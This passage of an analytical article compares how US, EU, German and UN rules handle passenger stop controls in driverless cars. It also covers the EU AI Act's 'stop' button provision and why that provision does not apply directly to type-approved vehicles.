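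The standard's stopping distances wouldn't limit how long a car can take to respond to a passenger. NHTSA isn't changing those distances, which it describes as addressing the standard's primary safety purpose. But Crowell reports that for cars without a pedal, the measurement would begin when the electronic braking command is sent. It would therefore exclude any time the software takes to process a passenger's press of the stop button before sending that command. If that takes two seconds at 100 km/h, the car travels 56 metres that the test doesn't count.

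NHTSA has a firmer view on what passengers should know. Sidley reports that the brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, because the agency tentatively concluded that passengers need this information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. A passenger could therefore be warned that the brakes are faulty, even though the law doesn't require the car to have a way for them to request a stop.

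AAMVA (2026), which represents motor vehicle and law enforcement administrators in the United States and Canada, raised the main formal objection on this point. In a letter dated 26 August, it argued that emergency crews need manual controls, especially when a car is disabled. It also warned that combining on-board braking with a separate passenger stop control would create ambiguity and serious risks without a standard for how the two work together. AAMVA wants NHTSA to set concrete requirements for this before it removes the pedal.

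The second argument is better. Suppose the driving system is swerving around a fallen cyclist when a passenger presses the stop button. Steering and braking share the tyres' limited grip, so braking hard at that moment could prevent the car from completing the swerve. Each manufacturer currently decides for itself whether the car finishes the swerve before responding to the button.

AAMVA's preferred remedy, keeping manual brake controls, would help passengers less. A brake pedal helps only if someone is sitting in front of it, and without a steering wheel that person could brake but not steer. An emergency crew also couldn't steer a stranded car out of an ambulance's way with only a brake.

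For now, NHTSA plans to deal with passenger stops through its power to investigate safety defects and oversee recalls. It can therefore act against a dangerous button without first writing a standard, but usually only after something has gone wrong. In the longer term, it intends to cover passenger stops in performance standards for automated driving. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* confirms that the agency is developing requirements for real-world driving separately, because the brake proposal covers only whether a car can physically stop when commanded.

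The proposal isn't law yet. NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period by 30 days, to 26 August, at the request of the law firm Varnum, and there is no sign of a final rule. Until one takes effect, manufacturers need an exemption to leave out the pedal. Sidley notes that the states keep considerable power over how driverless cars operate, so a state could act on passenger controls before NHTSA does.

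### The European Union: a right to request a manoeuvre

The EU already requires the driverless vehicles it approves to have a control that passengers can use to request a stop. Point 6.3 of Annex II to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the automated driving system to give occupants "means to request a minimal risk manoeuvre to stop the fully automated vehicle". The control could be a button, a screen option or something else.

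The word "request" leaves the passenger's authority unclear. The regulation doesn't specify when the car may keep driving despite a request, or how soon it must stop. Once the manoeuvre begins, the car must come to a full standstill "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road. This wording fits a safe-parking button quite well, but it also allows the car to stop in its lane when nowhere safer is available.

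The regulation's rules on on-board operators also support this reading. An on-board operator is a person who may be present in the vehicle to assist passengers and supervise some of its decisions. This person can also "request" a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the ADS must carry on driving when they do. It would be odd if the same request from an untrained passenger took control away from the ADS.

A fallback system could still carry out the manoeuvre, since the regulation's definition of an ADS may be broad enough to include a backup computer. The backup would have to take the traffic and the road into account, so a fallback with its own sensors would be better suited to the task. If the system simply braked in the current lane, the manufacturer would struggle to show that the car had stopped in the safest possible place. A manufacturer might be able to add a button that triggers this simpler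 stop alongside the required control, but would then have to justify the extra risk.

The regulation has separate rules for getting out of the vehicle. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock when it is safe, and passengers must have a way out once the vehicle has stopped. If the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, passengers must also be able to call that person over an audiovisual link.

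The manufacturer is responsible for dealing with misuse. The European Commission's definition of operational safety includes hazards from occupants' reasonably foreseeable misuse and errors, and the manufacturer's application for approval must describe how the controls are protected against simple unauthorised use. The Commission doesn't prescribe a cover or a warning label, but a manufacturer would find it difficult to defend a button that a child could easily press while the car is in a motorway lane.

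The regulation requires the car to record the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, with the reason where appropriate, and messages to and from a remote operator. It doesn't list a passenger's request as a separate event. If the request triggers a manoeuvre, it may be recorded as the reason, but if the car doesn't respond, the regulation doesn't clearly require any record. Investigators would need such a record to examine a complaint that a button did nothing.

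These rules cover automated valet parking and vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended them in March 2026 without changing point 6.3. The amendment clears the way for unlimited numbers of valet-parking systems, while other driverless vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year.

The amendment adds a test in which a person inside a self-parking car intervenes through its driving equipment or controls. The car must then continue the driving task according to its manufacturer's declared strategy. The regulator checks that the car follows this strategy but lets the manufacturer choose between parking and an immediate stop. The choice matters less at the valet-parking limit of 30 km/h than it would on a fast road.

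### Germany and the United Nations

Germany gives passengers stronger authority. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act requires that the technical supervisor, a person who oversees the vehicle from outside, or the occupants be able to deactivate the autonomous driving function at any time. The vehicle must then put itself into a minimal risk condition.

The phrase "at any time" is hard to reconcile with a button that the car ignores near the destination, or one that works only after remote staff agree. Pressing the button is therefore at least a command, and the word "deactivate" suggests an override. But the vehicle must still reach the minimal risk condition by itself, so something on board must remain able to control it.

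The Act therefore permits both a safe-parking button and a fallback button, but not one that merely cuts the power. A button that brakes regardless of the surroundings would also be hard to justify, because the Act defines the minimal risk condition in terms of the greatest possible safety for other people, with due regard to the traffic.

A vehicle in Germany may have to satisfy both EU and German rules, since the EU regulation lets member states regulate how approved vehicles operate. A single control can satisfy both if it always works and always leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre.

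United Nations Regulation No. 185, adopted in June 2026, isn't in force yet, and governments can object to it until about the end of January 2027. Because it relies on a manufacturer's safety case, much will depend on how approval authorities judge the argument for a particular design. An authority could reasonably ask a company with a safe-parking button what happens when the main software has failed, and ask one with a fallback button what happens on a level crossing.

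The regulation belongs to a system in which participating countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United States isn't part of that system, so the regulation won't fill the gap in the American rules.

### The "stop" button in the EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is the best-known law that mentions a stop button. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under paragraph 4(e), the people assigned to oversee a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in it or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

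This doesn't give robotaxi passengers a right to a button, for two reasons. The first is that the provision is about people with an oversight role, which an operator's remote supervisor might have but a paying passenger normally doesn't.

Second, Article 14 doesn't apply directly to type-approved cars, meaning models that an authority has approved for sale. Article 2(2) exempts AI systems from most of the Act's requirements if they are in products covered by certain existing safety laws, including the EU's vehicle-approval regulations. Lawmakers wanted to avoid putting each car through two overlapping approval systems.

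The Act instead works through the vehicle rules. Its Article 109 amends Regulation 2019/2144, the EU's general vehicle safety regulation, to require the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components under Article 11 of that regulation. The Commission used Article 11 to adopt its 2022 rules for driverless vehicles and the March 2026 amendment. A future revision of those rules could therefore include the idea of a stop button from Article 14 of the Act, perhaps by replacing the passenger's "request" with a firmer command.

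Even then, the choice between the two designs would remain open, because "a halt in a safe state" could mean parking at the kerb under the main software's control or stopping under a fallback system. To decide between them, the Commission would have to specify what counts as safe on a given road and which software must still be working when someone presses the button.
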